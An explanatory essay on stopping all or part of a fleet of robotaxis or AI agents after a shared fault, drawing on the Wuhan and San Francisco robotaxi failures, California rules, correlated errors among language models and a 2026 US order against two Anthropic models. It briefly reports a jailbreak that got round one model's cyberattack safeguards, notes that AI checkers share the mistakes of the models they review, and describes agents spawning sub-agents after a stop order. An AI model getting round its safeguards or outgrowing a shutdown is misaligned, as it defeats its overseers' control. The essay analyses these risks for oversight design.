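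China also approved its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated driving on July 30, to take effect on July 1, 2027. Drafting began in 2025, so the failure in Wuhan did not prompt the standard, but part of it is directly relevant to that failure. The draft completed in June allowed remote assistance but barred the driving system from depending on it. According to 王, the draft requires a car whose connection or remote help fails to handle the situation with its own equipment, for example by slowing down and pulling over. 央视新闻's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), a state television report on the final standard, confirms that it sets requirements for when a car must begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre and how it must do so.

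How much this helps will depend on what counts as an acceptable manoeuvre. If 凤凰网 is right, the cars in Wuhan reacted without outside help by stopping in traffic. A useful test would cut the connection to many cars at once on a busy road and check where they end up. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026) links the failure to a proposed road safety law with specific duties for makers of autonomous vehicles, but that summary is AI-generated and is weak evidence that the failure led to the proposal.

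### Different AI models often make the same mistakes

All instances of one AI model have the same learned parameters, and therefore the same weaknesses. Their behavior varies because their instructions differ and their output usually involves some randomness. But if a certain kind of message misleads one, an operator should expect it to mislead many.

The failure in Wuhan was confined to one company, Baidu, and Pony AI's cars in other cities kept running. Evidence suggests that language model failures may not stay within one company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. They excluded questions that either model got right, since two good models will agree on those anyway.

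They used two existing collections of multiple-choice results. One, from the Helm leaderboard, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. Each question has three wrong options, so two models that both chose a wrong option at random would agree a third of the time. The models actually agreed 60% of the time on average. The other collection, from the AI platform Hugging Face, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which have ten options. There the models agreed 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict.

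Models from the same company had more errors in common, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. The more accurate two models were, the more often their remaining errors coincided, even when different companies had built them. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

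Some of this agreement comes from the questions rather than the models. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people who miss an exam question also tend to pick the same one. Sometimes the answer key is wrong. An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 did. In some of these cases the question was flawed, so the models had good reason to agree. Random choice is therefore too low a baseline, and the raw percentages overstate how much the models' mistakes overlap. The finding that more accurate models overlap more is harder to explain this way.

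Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model that each firm picked at random. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked people at random. This comparison needs care too, because competent recruiters would also agree on who is unqualified, and 20 perfect rankings would exclude the same 75% of applicants. But the simulation does show that an applicant whom one company's model rejects can't count on an independent assessment from another's.

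The studies tested models that are now well behind the best ones, and they tested answers to questions rather than actions. An agent works through many steps with its own tools and instructions, which could make two agents that start with the same mistake diverge or make both agents' errors worse. So the figures can't be used as β for agent fleets, but they are evidence against assuming that β is zero between companies. If agents from several operators fall for the same fraudulent invoice, shutting down one operator's fleet doesn't stop the others from paying it.

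They also bear on a common safeguard, having one AI model check another's work. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A checker from another company is still better than a second copy of the same model, but it is not as independent as a second pump with its own power supply. For actions that would be hard to undo, a fixed spending limit or a human approval provides protection that doesn't depend on the checker's judgement.

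### One fix for the whole fleet

A company can repair its fleet through the same connections that spread the fault. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo sent its vehicles a software update to help them handle dead traffic lights more decisively, The Next Web reported. Human drivers can't be updated together, so what one driver learns at a dark junction doesn't reach thousands of others.

Common software can be worthwhile even if it makes mass failures more likely, because a fix can be shared across the fleet. Suppose the earlier fleet of 1,000 units, with a β of 1%, moves onto one common system. The operator can now correct errors so well that each unit fails half as often, but β rises to 10%. The average falls from 0.1 to 0.05 unit failures an hour, but the whole fleet fails together about once in 23 years instead of once in 114. For a fleet of shopping agents, that is probably a good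 trade. For cars that might all stop on the way to a hospital, the city may prefer the older system because the whole fleet fails together less often, which the operator's average doesn't show.

Operators also have to decide how fast to send a fix. Sending it to every unit at once removes the known fault soonest, but it also spreads any error in the fix to the whole fleet. Trying it on a few units first limits that risk but leaves the rest exposed to the original fault for longer. The new Chinese standard requires carmakers' safety management systems to cover over-the-air updates and allows regulators to review those systems periodically (Xiao and Ge, 2026, *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*).

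An agent operator can deliver a fix even faster than a robotaxi company, because it replaces the model on its own servers and each instance uses the new version the next time its harness calls the model. The fix doesn't reach copies that other people run on their own machines, and it doesn't correct faulty instructions that a deployer wrote. The effects of a repair to a language model are also harder to confine than those of a change to one rule in ordinary software, because training away one fault can alter other behaviour. An operator that keeps the previous version ready can at least go back to it if the new one is worse.

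## Choosing how much of a fleet to stop

Until an operator has a fix for a shared fault, somebody has to decide how much of the fleet should keep running. They can clear one area, withdraw one function (such as freeway driving or an agent's access to payments), or suspend everything. Stopping too little leaves people exposed to the fault, but stopping too much takes a working service away from people who rely on it and, with cars, can also fill the streets with stopped vehicles.

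The person deciding how much of a fleet to stop rarely knows the cause yet and has to guess what the fault is tied to. If robotaxis misjudge the water in one flooded underpass, keeping them out of that underpass is enough. But if they brake for no apparent reason all over the city, no partial measure is sure to prevent it.

### Clearing an area

California clears an area with emergency geofencing messages, which any emergency response official may send. The people who can have a single car stopped can therefore also keep a whole fleet away. Section 38751, as FindLaw reproduces it, defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that requires immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. This definition covers a gas leak but not a parade that the city has planned for months.

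The message must identify a location by street address, junction, coordinates or another customary description. It must state that the operator's vehicles are to leave or avoid the area, and give an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. The official can use any "commonly available" means of communication, and the law sets no maximum size for the area.

An agency has to prepare before it can rely on geofencing messages. After an official gives notice that they want to send them, the operator has 30 business days, about six weeks, to supply the necessary information. A fire department that hasn't prepared before a fire may have to use the emergency telephone line instead. While preparing, the agency and the operator can also agree on how to verify messages, because a false one could empty a district of robotaxis.

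After receiving a message, the operator has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. A car going 25 miles an hour covers about four-fifths of a mile in that time, so a robotaxi several blocks away could drive up to the fire before the operator had to redirect it.

The avoidance area lasts for the time stated in the message, and an official may extend it. An early version of the rules, shown as deleted text in the California DMV's *Express Terms*, barred vehicles from operating in the area until the agency that had closed it allowed them back. Commenters objected that this went beyond AB 1777, and the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department agreed and changed the text.

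An avoidance area therefore expires without anyone having to lift it. If an official forgets to extend the time under the adopted rule, robotaxis may return while the fire is still burning, whereas forgetting to reopen a street under the draft would have kept them out indefinitely. Neither the statute nor the rule explains how to reopen an area early.

### Leaving an area takes longer than the order to leave

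The deployment rules in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* give the operator two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet", but they set no deadline for the last car to leave. The geofencing provisions also don't require the operator to tell the official when the area is clear. The DMV's press release describes a stronger rule, under which any vehicle inside the zone must exit and no more may enter. The DMV could probably still use its general power over unreasonable risks to act against an operator whose cars lingered, but a fire captain can't assume that the street will be empty after two minutes.

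A car may fail to leave because fire engines have blocked the only way out or because a passenger is getting in or out. A car that has lost its connection, as the cars in Wuhan probably had, never receives the instruction. In the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, many of the cars in the way had already stopped because they could not handle the dead traffic lights, and an order to leave would not have enabled them to do so.

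*California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) describes the state's 30-minute limit on blocking responders, which is stricter in this respect because it applies regardless of what instructions the operator sent. But 30 minutes is a long time to block responders at a fire. It would help if the geofencing rule also required the operator to report, a few minutes after the message, how many cars remain inside the area and where they are. The operator must already monitor each car's status, so it should have most of that information.

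There appears to be no published account of an official sending a geofencing message since the duty took effect on July 1, 2026. This is weak evidence that nobody has sent one, because section 38751 does not require anyone to report the messages and a successful one would give newspapers little to report. The public record therefore doesn't yet show how long a fleet takes to clear an area.

### Restrictions short of suspension

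A geofencing message lasts only as long as an emergency, but the DMV can restrict an operator's permit if a fault persists. Until April 2026, it could only suspend or revoke the permit. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV took such action against just two companies after it first authorised driverless testing and deployment.

In October 2021 a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV quickly revoked the company's permit. Federal investigators traced the crash to small rounding errors that had made the driving software shut down. They accepted Pony.ai's repair and saw no need to take the three affected vehicles off the road permanently. By late 2022 the DMV had given the permit back, on condition that the cars carried a safety driver.

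Suspending a service that gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week is a much bigger decision than pulling a handful of test cars, which few people would notice. A regulator with no milder option will tend to wait until the evidence justifies a suspension. In August 2023, when Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews, the DMV settled for a voluntary cut in the fleet because it had no power to order one.

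The new rules allow the DMV to order the following, alone or in combination:

- fewer vehicles on the road each day, everywhere or in one area
- a smaller operational design domain, for example without certain districts, types of road or kinds of weather
- shorter operating hours
- a test driver or support worker in the car.

The list is open-ended, and the DMV's press release also mentions speed limits.

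The DMV can impose a restriction immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", which the *Express Terms* define as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can be completed. The operator may request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. The DMV can also act immediately on a few other grounds, such as misrepresentation of safety information. In most other cases, it must give 30 days' written notice, so a fault that is a nuisance but not a serious danger can continue for a month unless the operator agrees to act sooner. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported in November that the DMV had used its immediate power to restrict Waymo's freeway driving.

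Each restriction suits a different kind of fault. Keeping the cars off freeways works when that is where they go wrong. Shorter hours help if the problem is darkness or rush-hour traffic. Cutting the number of cars is the least targeted restriction, because the remaining cars all run the same software, so a failure they share stops fewer cars but is no less likely to happen. A person in the car can deal with the widest range of faults, provided they have time to react, but an operator with thousands of driverless cars does not have thousands of drivers on standby.

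A regulator with milder powers may use them when the situation calls for a severe measure. Cruise's crash with the pedestrian came only weeks after the company voluntarily cut its fleet. The smaller fleet made such a crash less likely on any given day, but did not change how a car would behave after hitting somebody. Under the old rules, however, the likely alternative to a mild restriction was often no restriction.

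### Partial stops for AI agents

An agent operator can restrict its service in most of the ways that California can restrict a robotaxi fleet, and in some others. But no regulator has a list of such measures to choose from, and the operator decides whether to use them.

| Robotaxis | AI agents | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Clear an area | Keep agents off one website or service | Trouble in one place |
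| Reduce the number of cars | Rate limit, a cap on how many requests a customer or the whole service can make in a given time | Harm that grows with volume |
| Withdraw a type of road or weather | Remove a tool or permission | A fault in one function |
| Shorten operating hours | Run agents only while staff are on duty | A fault that staff can put right if they see it |
| Put a person in the car | Require approval before each action | A fault that a person can spot in time |
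| No close equivalent | Suspend one customer | Misuse, or bad instructions, by one deployer |
| Return to earlier driving software | Withdraw a model version | A fault that arrived with that version |

A rate limit helps against agents that flood a help desk with messages, because half as many messages do roughly half as much harm. It does little to stop an agent from emptying a bank account in one transfer.

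When an operator removes a tool, the harness stops carrying out that kind of request, whatever the model produces. This can fail because tools overlap. If the operator of the office vending machine removed the payment tool but left a web browser and a stored card number, the agent might still be able to order fish through a supplier's checkout page. The operator would have to withdraw the card number as well.

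Suspending a customer is precise when the customer is the problem, but it also cuts off everyone that customer serves, and a determined abuser can open another account. Withdrawing a model version affects far more people. They can usually move to an older version, but it has its own faults, and deployers may have written their instructions for the newer one.

Keeping agents off one service could be a useful counterpart to the geofencing message. If agents trying to book appointments overwhelmed a hospital's website, the hospital could ask the main operators to keep all their agents off the site for two hours. The operators' harnesses could block connections to the site's address, and the agents would not need time to leave, as a car does when it has to drive out of a burning street. However, no American law gives the hospital a right to have its request obeyed.

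### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold two models from some of their users, and the company withdrew them from everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) begins the story with Mythos, a model so good at hacking that Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. From April, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. On June 9, the company released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

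Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos, citing a national security threat but giving no details. The models stayed up. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a written directive, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.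 The reported 90-minute deadline therefore applied to the phone demand, not to the legal order, which Anthropic carried out in under five hours.

The directive formally left Americans free to use the models, but it required a government licence before any foreign national could use them, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios reported that the company was already keeping out foreign adversaries, but Herrera and Nolan found that it had no effective way to verify a user's nationality. A French engineer in Chicago may have the same employer, internet connection and type of account as the American at the next desk. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter warned of criminal and civil penalties, so even a mostly accurate filter would have been a serious legal risk.

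Anthropic switched off two models on its own service and left its other models running. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also offered the two models, so Anthropic asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. An operator that sells its models through other companies needs their cooperation to shut the models down.

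### The case for and against the order

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official told Axios that the government did not consider other companies' models national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to cooperate and that the government had acted reluctantly. Another source familiar with the government's thinking said that it would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix or pause the model instead of dismissing the problem as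 isolated.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the technique had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic suspected that no company could yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading company could release a new one.

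Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's research at Anthropic's request and called the government's response far out of line with it. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. On the published evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about the jailbreak. The government's argument is stronger on the abilities behind the safeguards, because a gap that is harmless in a weaker model could matter in one as capable as Mythos. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), federal testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency told Anthropic that its first repairs were not good enough.

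Access returned in stages. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline. The Commerce Department ended the controls on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Lutnick's notice, which Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes, referred to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. Both models came back on July 1, nearly three weeks after they went offline.

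### Where an operator can divide its fleet

The episode suggests that an operator can stop part of a service only along divisions it has already built into it. The government divided people by nationality because export law does. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never before treated access to an AI model as an export, and that its published opinions had treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. Anthropic's service divided people by account and organisation. The company had no way to match these to nationalities, so it could comply only by removing everybody.

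Two narrower measures in the same dispute did work, and both applied to specific customers of Anthropic. Some weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. The exemption of June 26 also went to named organisations. It included their foreign employees, so Anthropic could apply it by customer without having to separate foreign users from others, which it could not do.

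Robotaxi operators build most of the divisions needed for a partial stop before they carry paying passengers. To get a deployment permit in California, a company must describe its operational design domain and certify that its cars can't drive themselves outside it. The software therefore already distinguishes between freeways and side streets, or between one district and the next. When the DMV removes a type of road from the permit, the operator changes a setting it already has. But Waymo would probably be as unable to carry out an order to stop serving foreign nationals as Anthropic was.

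But the June case is an imperfect test. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Amodei called Lutnick after reading the letter to say that it effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal. If so, the government wanted a full stop and used export law to get one. A company able to check passports might have kept serving its American users that night, but the government might then have looked for another way to cut them off.

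An operator can also stop part of a fleet along a dividing line it didn't build in advance, if it has time to add one, and a rough line will do if the order tolerates mistakes. If the government had given Anthropic a week to keep out most foreign users, the company could have limited the models to business customers with American addresses. That partial stop would have cut off more people than necessary and missed a few foreign employees of those customers. The actual order ruled this out because it combined a few hours' notice, an exact criterion and criminal penalties for getting it wrong.

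Companies may now prepare for the same demand. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises them to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could mean collecting passports on a very large scale, which is a large burden for a filter that may never be needed.

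Dividing a fleet by customer, country, tool or model version takes less work, because operators already use most of these divisions for billing and security. A regulator that knew in advance which divisions a company could apply, and how fast, would be less likely to order a broader shutdown than it intends. California gets this information about robotaxis from the permit application. For AI agents, each operator could file a short document with the regulator and test it once or twice a year.

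### Stopping at once or finishing the task

An operator can stop all or part of a fleet immediately, or let each unit finish its current task and take no new ones. Engineers often call the slower method draining. With robotaxis, draining means dispatch stops accepting bookings, cars with passengers complete their trips, and empty cars drive to the depot. Waymo's cars often drive empty, so much of the fleet could head back immediately.

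Whether a faulty car should finish its trip or stop abruptly depends on which is more dangerous. Let *r* be the rate at which the fault causes accidents while the car is driving, *t* the time left in the trip, and *p* the chance that an abrupt stop causes an accident. When *r* × *t* is small, it approximates the chance that the fault causes an accident before the trip ends. In that case, if the accidents are equally serious, finishing the trip is safer when *r* × *t* is less than *p*.

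Suppose a fault causes one accident per 1,000 hours of driving and the average car has 15 minutes left in its trip. Letting a car finish then carries a 1 in 4,000 risk of an accident. If 1 in 1,000 abrupt stops leads to a collision, finishing is four times safer than stopping. If the fault instead causes one accident every 100 hours, the risk of finishing rises to 1 in 400, and the cars should stop at once. These numbers are invented, but the same comparison could sensibly lead an operator to let its cars finish their trips after one fault and stop them immediately after another.

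The risk of stopping also depends on the place. It is low in a car park and high in the middle lane of an elevated road, where passengers in Wuhan were stopped. A third option is therefore to let the car drive only as far as the nearest safe place. The California DMV's rules require operators to describe how a car whose driving system fails will come to a controlled stop, moving a safe distance from the traffic lanes where practicable. When the DMV suspends a permit, the operator must "cease all further deployments" of the affected vehicles, but the rule does not specify what to do with a car that has a passenger aboard when the order arrives.

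For AI agents, an immediate halt is safer when each further action could do irreversible harm. An agent sending private files to a stranger, breaking into a computer or spending a customer's savings should not finish its task, because the task itself is harmful. Draining is safer when the agent's work is sound but an interruption would leave it in a bad state. An agent moving a company's records between databases may have deleted some from the old one but not yet written them to the new one, and an agent handling refunds may have paid a customer but not yet cancelled the order.

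Draining agents is harder to control than draining taxis. A taxi ride has a destination and usually ends within the hour, while an agent's task may run much longer, and a large task may require the agent to start sub-agents. If the operator counts each sub-agent as part of the old task, the fleet could keep growing after the order to stop. A drain therefore needs a deadline and a ban on starting new instances, including sub-agents.

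An operator can often avoid the choice by letting each instance finish its current step rather than its whole task. The harness already runs one action at a time, so it can complete the database write, save the record of what the agent has done and then stop calling the model. The harness could also remove the tools that change things and keep the read-only ones, so that the agent can report what it has left unfinished but can't add to it. Both methods depend on software that the operator or deployer has written and tested beforehand. Fable 5 stopped answering on the evening of June 12, so agents running on it could not have used the model to wind down their work. Whether they left that work in good order would have depended on how each deployer had built its harness.

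## How long it takes people to step in

Somebody usually has to decide on a stop, whatever its size, and that takes time. A person or an alarm has to detect the problem, and a message has to cross a network. The message may then wait until a staff member is free, and that person needs time to understand the situation and choose a response.

On an ordinary day, people answer a robotaxi's request for help within seconds. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, the delays grew so long that the mayor texted one of Waymo's chief executives about a robotaxi blocking a fire engine.

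### Network delay

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven autonomous vehicle companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) about their remote staff. None would say how often these staff step in, but all except Aurora and Tesla gave figures for network delay. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the average one-way delay ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. May Mobility reported the longest worst-case delay, 500 milliseconds.

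A moving car covers some distance before a message arrives. The table converts several of the reported delays into metres.

| One-way network delay | Reported for | Distance at 25 mph | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | May Mobility, low end of its usual range | 1.1 m | 2.9 m |
| 150 ms | Waymo, staff in the United States | 1.7 m | 4.4 m |
| 250 ms | Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 2.8 m | 7.3 m |
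| 300 ms | Motional, from car to staff | 3.4 m | 8.7 m |
| 500 ms | May Mobility, worst case | 5.6 m | 14.5 m |

The network delays both the car's question and the answer, so the car travels roughly twice as far before a reply arrives as it does during a one-way delay. At 65 miles an hour, a car that sends its question to the Philippines travels about 14.5 metres during the network delay alone.

That would be alarming if the person were steering. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Staff who only advise don't have to prevent a collision, because the software in the car does the braking. Tesla is the only one of the seven whose staff may drive a car directly, as a last resort and at up to 10 miles an hour. A car at that speed moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds,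 which is enough to hit someone standing near the bumper, so Tesla's missing figure matters more than most.

Companies can also plan for cases where remote staff don't reply. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, told Markey that an Aurora truck that got no reply would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This is a good rule where there is a hard shoulder, but a robotaxi in the middle of a city junction has fewer places to go.

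Waymo told Markey in a letter that the average time from a request to its answer, including network delay, is "a matter of seconds", and that the car's software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone replies. So even on a normal day, people account for most of the delay. Markey had also asked for the worst case. Waymo did not give one, though its cars had been through a very bad one two months earlier.

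### The San Francisco blackout

Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city. Traffic lights went out across the affected area. The most detailed account of what Waymo's cars did is the company's January 30 filing, which answered questions from the CPUC, a state regulator (Waymo, 2026).

Some traffic lights were dark by noon, and Waymo's cars handled them for several hours. Their software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to remote assistance to confirm that it can cross, and waits at the junction for the answer. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some cars because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests to remote assistance rose far above their usual level and the answers slowed down. At about 5:55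 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Waymo had 829 cars driving there during those hours, an average of nearly two long stops per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, both misreported the stops as more than 1,500 cars. The total also includes stops unrelated to dark traffic lights, such as waits in heavy traffic.

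More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, so at most 63 ended with somebody retrieving the car. This is consistent with the 62 retrievals a Waymo spokesperson told KQED about and the SFCTA's count of at least 63. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved.

The filing does not give the length of the stops beyond the two-minute minimum, and Waymo declined in March to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to the SFCTA. The DMV's new rules require operators to report how many minutes an immobilised car stood in the road and whether several stopped at once, according to the California State Assembly, but only for cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away. About 1,530 of the 1,593 stops would therefore appear to fall outside the DMV's reports, even if some blocked a junction for half an hour.

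Mary Ellen Carroll, director of San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, testified at a city hearing on March 2, 2026 that her department called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times and that one staff member was on hold for 53 minutes, The Voice of San Francisco reported. That wait was nearly 13,000 times as long as a network delay of 250 milliseconds. Carroll also remembered trouble with the cars starting almost as soon as the power went out, which is hard to reconcile with the untroubled first hours described in Waymo's filing.

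Besides the traffic jams, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, according to the SFCTA's summary of the hearing. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

### The mayor's texts

Mayor Daniel Lurie could reach the company faster by messaging Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a reprint from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, reproduces his messages. At 5:46 p.m. he told her that a car was keeping a fire engine from reaching a fire on Grant Avenue. He sent five messages in three hours, and she answered the first ones with a thumbs-up emoji.

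The two also spoke by phone. Lurie told reporters two days later that he had called to ask for the cars to come off the road immediately and that Waymo had complied. The suspension came nine minutes after his first text, but the messages don't show when the call took place, so it is unclear whether he caused it. At 8:24 p.m., after the call, Mawakana wrote that all the locations he had reported were clear. Lurie then asked whether the cars were off the roads completely, although Waymo had stopped taking passengers two and a half hours earlier.

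Carroll said that the mayor got through almost at once. The emergency line should have been at least as fast, and the mayor of a smaller city may not have a chief executive's number. At the March hearing, Waymo's incident response manager, Sam Cooper, accepted full responsibility for the gaps in communication.

### Why the answers took so long

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts at first suspected the blackout had knocked out mobile phone service and cut the cars off from remote staff. Three days after the blackout, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) said that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the outage, but that a sudden rise in confirmation requests had created a backlog. Waymo's explanation is more convincing, since requests can pile up in front of staff only if the network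 delivers them. Surfing Complexity's blog post *Saturation* (2025) also attributes the episode to more work arriving than the people on duty could handle.

A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen. Assume that 800 cars each send one request at the same moment and that a person needs two minutes to deal with each. Both numbers are assumptions, although the first is close to the 829 cars that passed through the area over 11 hours. For the number of staff, take the roughly 70 people whom Waymo had on duty worldwide in February 2026, since it has published no figure for the night of the blackout. The time to clear the queue is the number of requests multiplied by the minutes per request and divided by the number of staff:

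800 × 2 ÷ 70 ≈ 23 minutes

Those 70 people also serve Waymo's other cities. If half of them are busy elsewhere, the queue takes about 46 minutes to clear.

| Time per request | 70 staff available | 35 staff available |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 23 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 57 minutes | 114 minutes |

The result depends heavily on the handling time. If requests had taken 15 seconds each, in line with Waymo's "matter of seconds", one round of requests would have cleared in a few minutes. The real backlog lasted much longer, so either the requests took longer than usual or the cars kept sending new ones.

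Repeated requests are likely, because a car that gets past one dark junction soon reaches another. Suppose each of the 800 cars drives for 15 minutes between requests. Seventy people who each take two minutes per request can answer 35 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every 23 minutes. It spends 15 of those minutes driving and the other eight standing still. At any moment, about 275 cars are stationary, and this continues until the lights come back or the operator takes cars off the road.

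At the March hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood pressed Waymo on why an emergency in San Francisco should depend on workers in the Philippines. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, replied that the workers' location had made no difference that night. The arithmetic supports him, since moving every remote worker to the United States would have saved a tenth of a second in each direction. Mahmood also demanded that Waymo be able to call on many more staff in an emergency. That would address the real problem, but it is expensive. In the example, clearing the queue within five minutes would take 320 people.

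Delays also depend on the order in which staff answer requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith observed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to release particular cars first. He speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause worse delays than a shortage of staff alone. In the 800-car example, a robotaxi that was blocking a fire engine and was 400th in line would wait more than 11 minutes for an answer, but only two if the system put it first.

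### When Waymo should have suspended service

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. He said Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble. He warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that regulators would be derelict if they didn't now demand proof that companies could cope with an earthquake.

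Waymo's own timeline supports him. It puts the surge in requests at about 5 p.m. and the suspension 55 minutes later. Cooper told the hearing that Waymo's protocol was to get riders to their destinations, so it did not immediately cancel trips and pause service. That is a good reason to let passengers finish their trips, but it doesn't explain why Waymo kept accepting new ones. Jain's explanation is better. He said PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic, and a company that expects power back within minutes has some reason to wait.

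William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, drew nearly the opposite lesson. He told the *Chronicle* that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been allowed to cross without the extra check by a person. He may well be right about dark traffic lights, given how many junctions the cars had already crossed. But his advice helps only in situations the software can already handle, and an earthquake would produce many that it can't.

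Waymo has since made changes that affect several of the delays. According to its filing, a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now sets off an internal alert, which should help the company notice the problem sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need to ask less often. In the 800-car example, removing nine requests in ten would cut the queue from 23 minutes to just over two with the same staff. The SFCTA also reported more training for the people who answer the emergency line and a system for sorting problems by urgency. Cooper said Waymo had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but he gave no numbers.

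The fix for dark traffic lights does not help with other surprises. On July 4, 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only car park for San Francisco's fireworks show, and others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses, according to KQED's *Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Lurie then asked the state to make companies show they can handle large crowds and changing traffic patterns. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars failed to get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Koopman had recommended pausing service, but the jams had already formed by the time Waymo did so.

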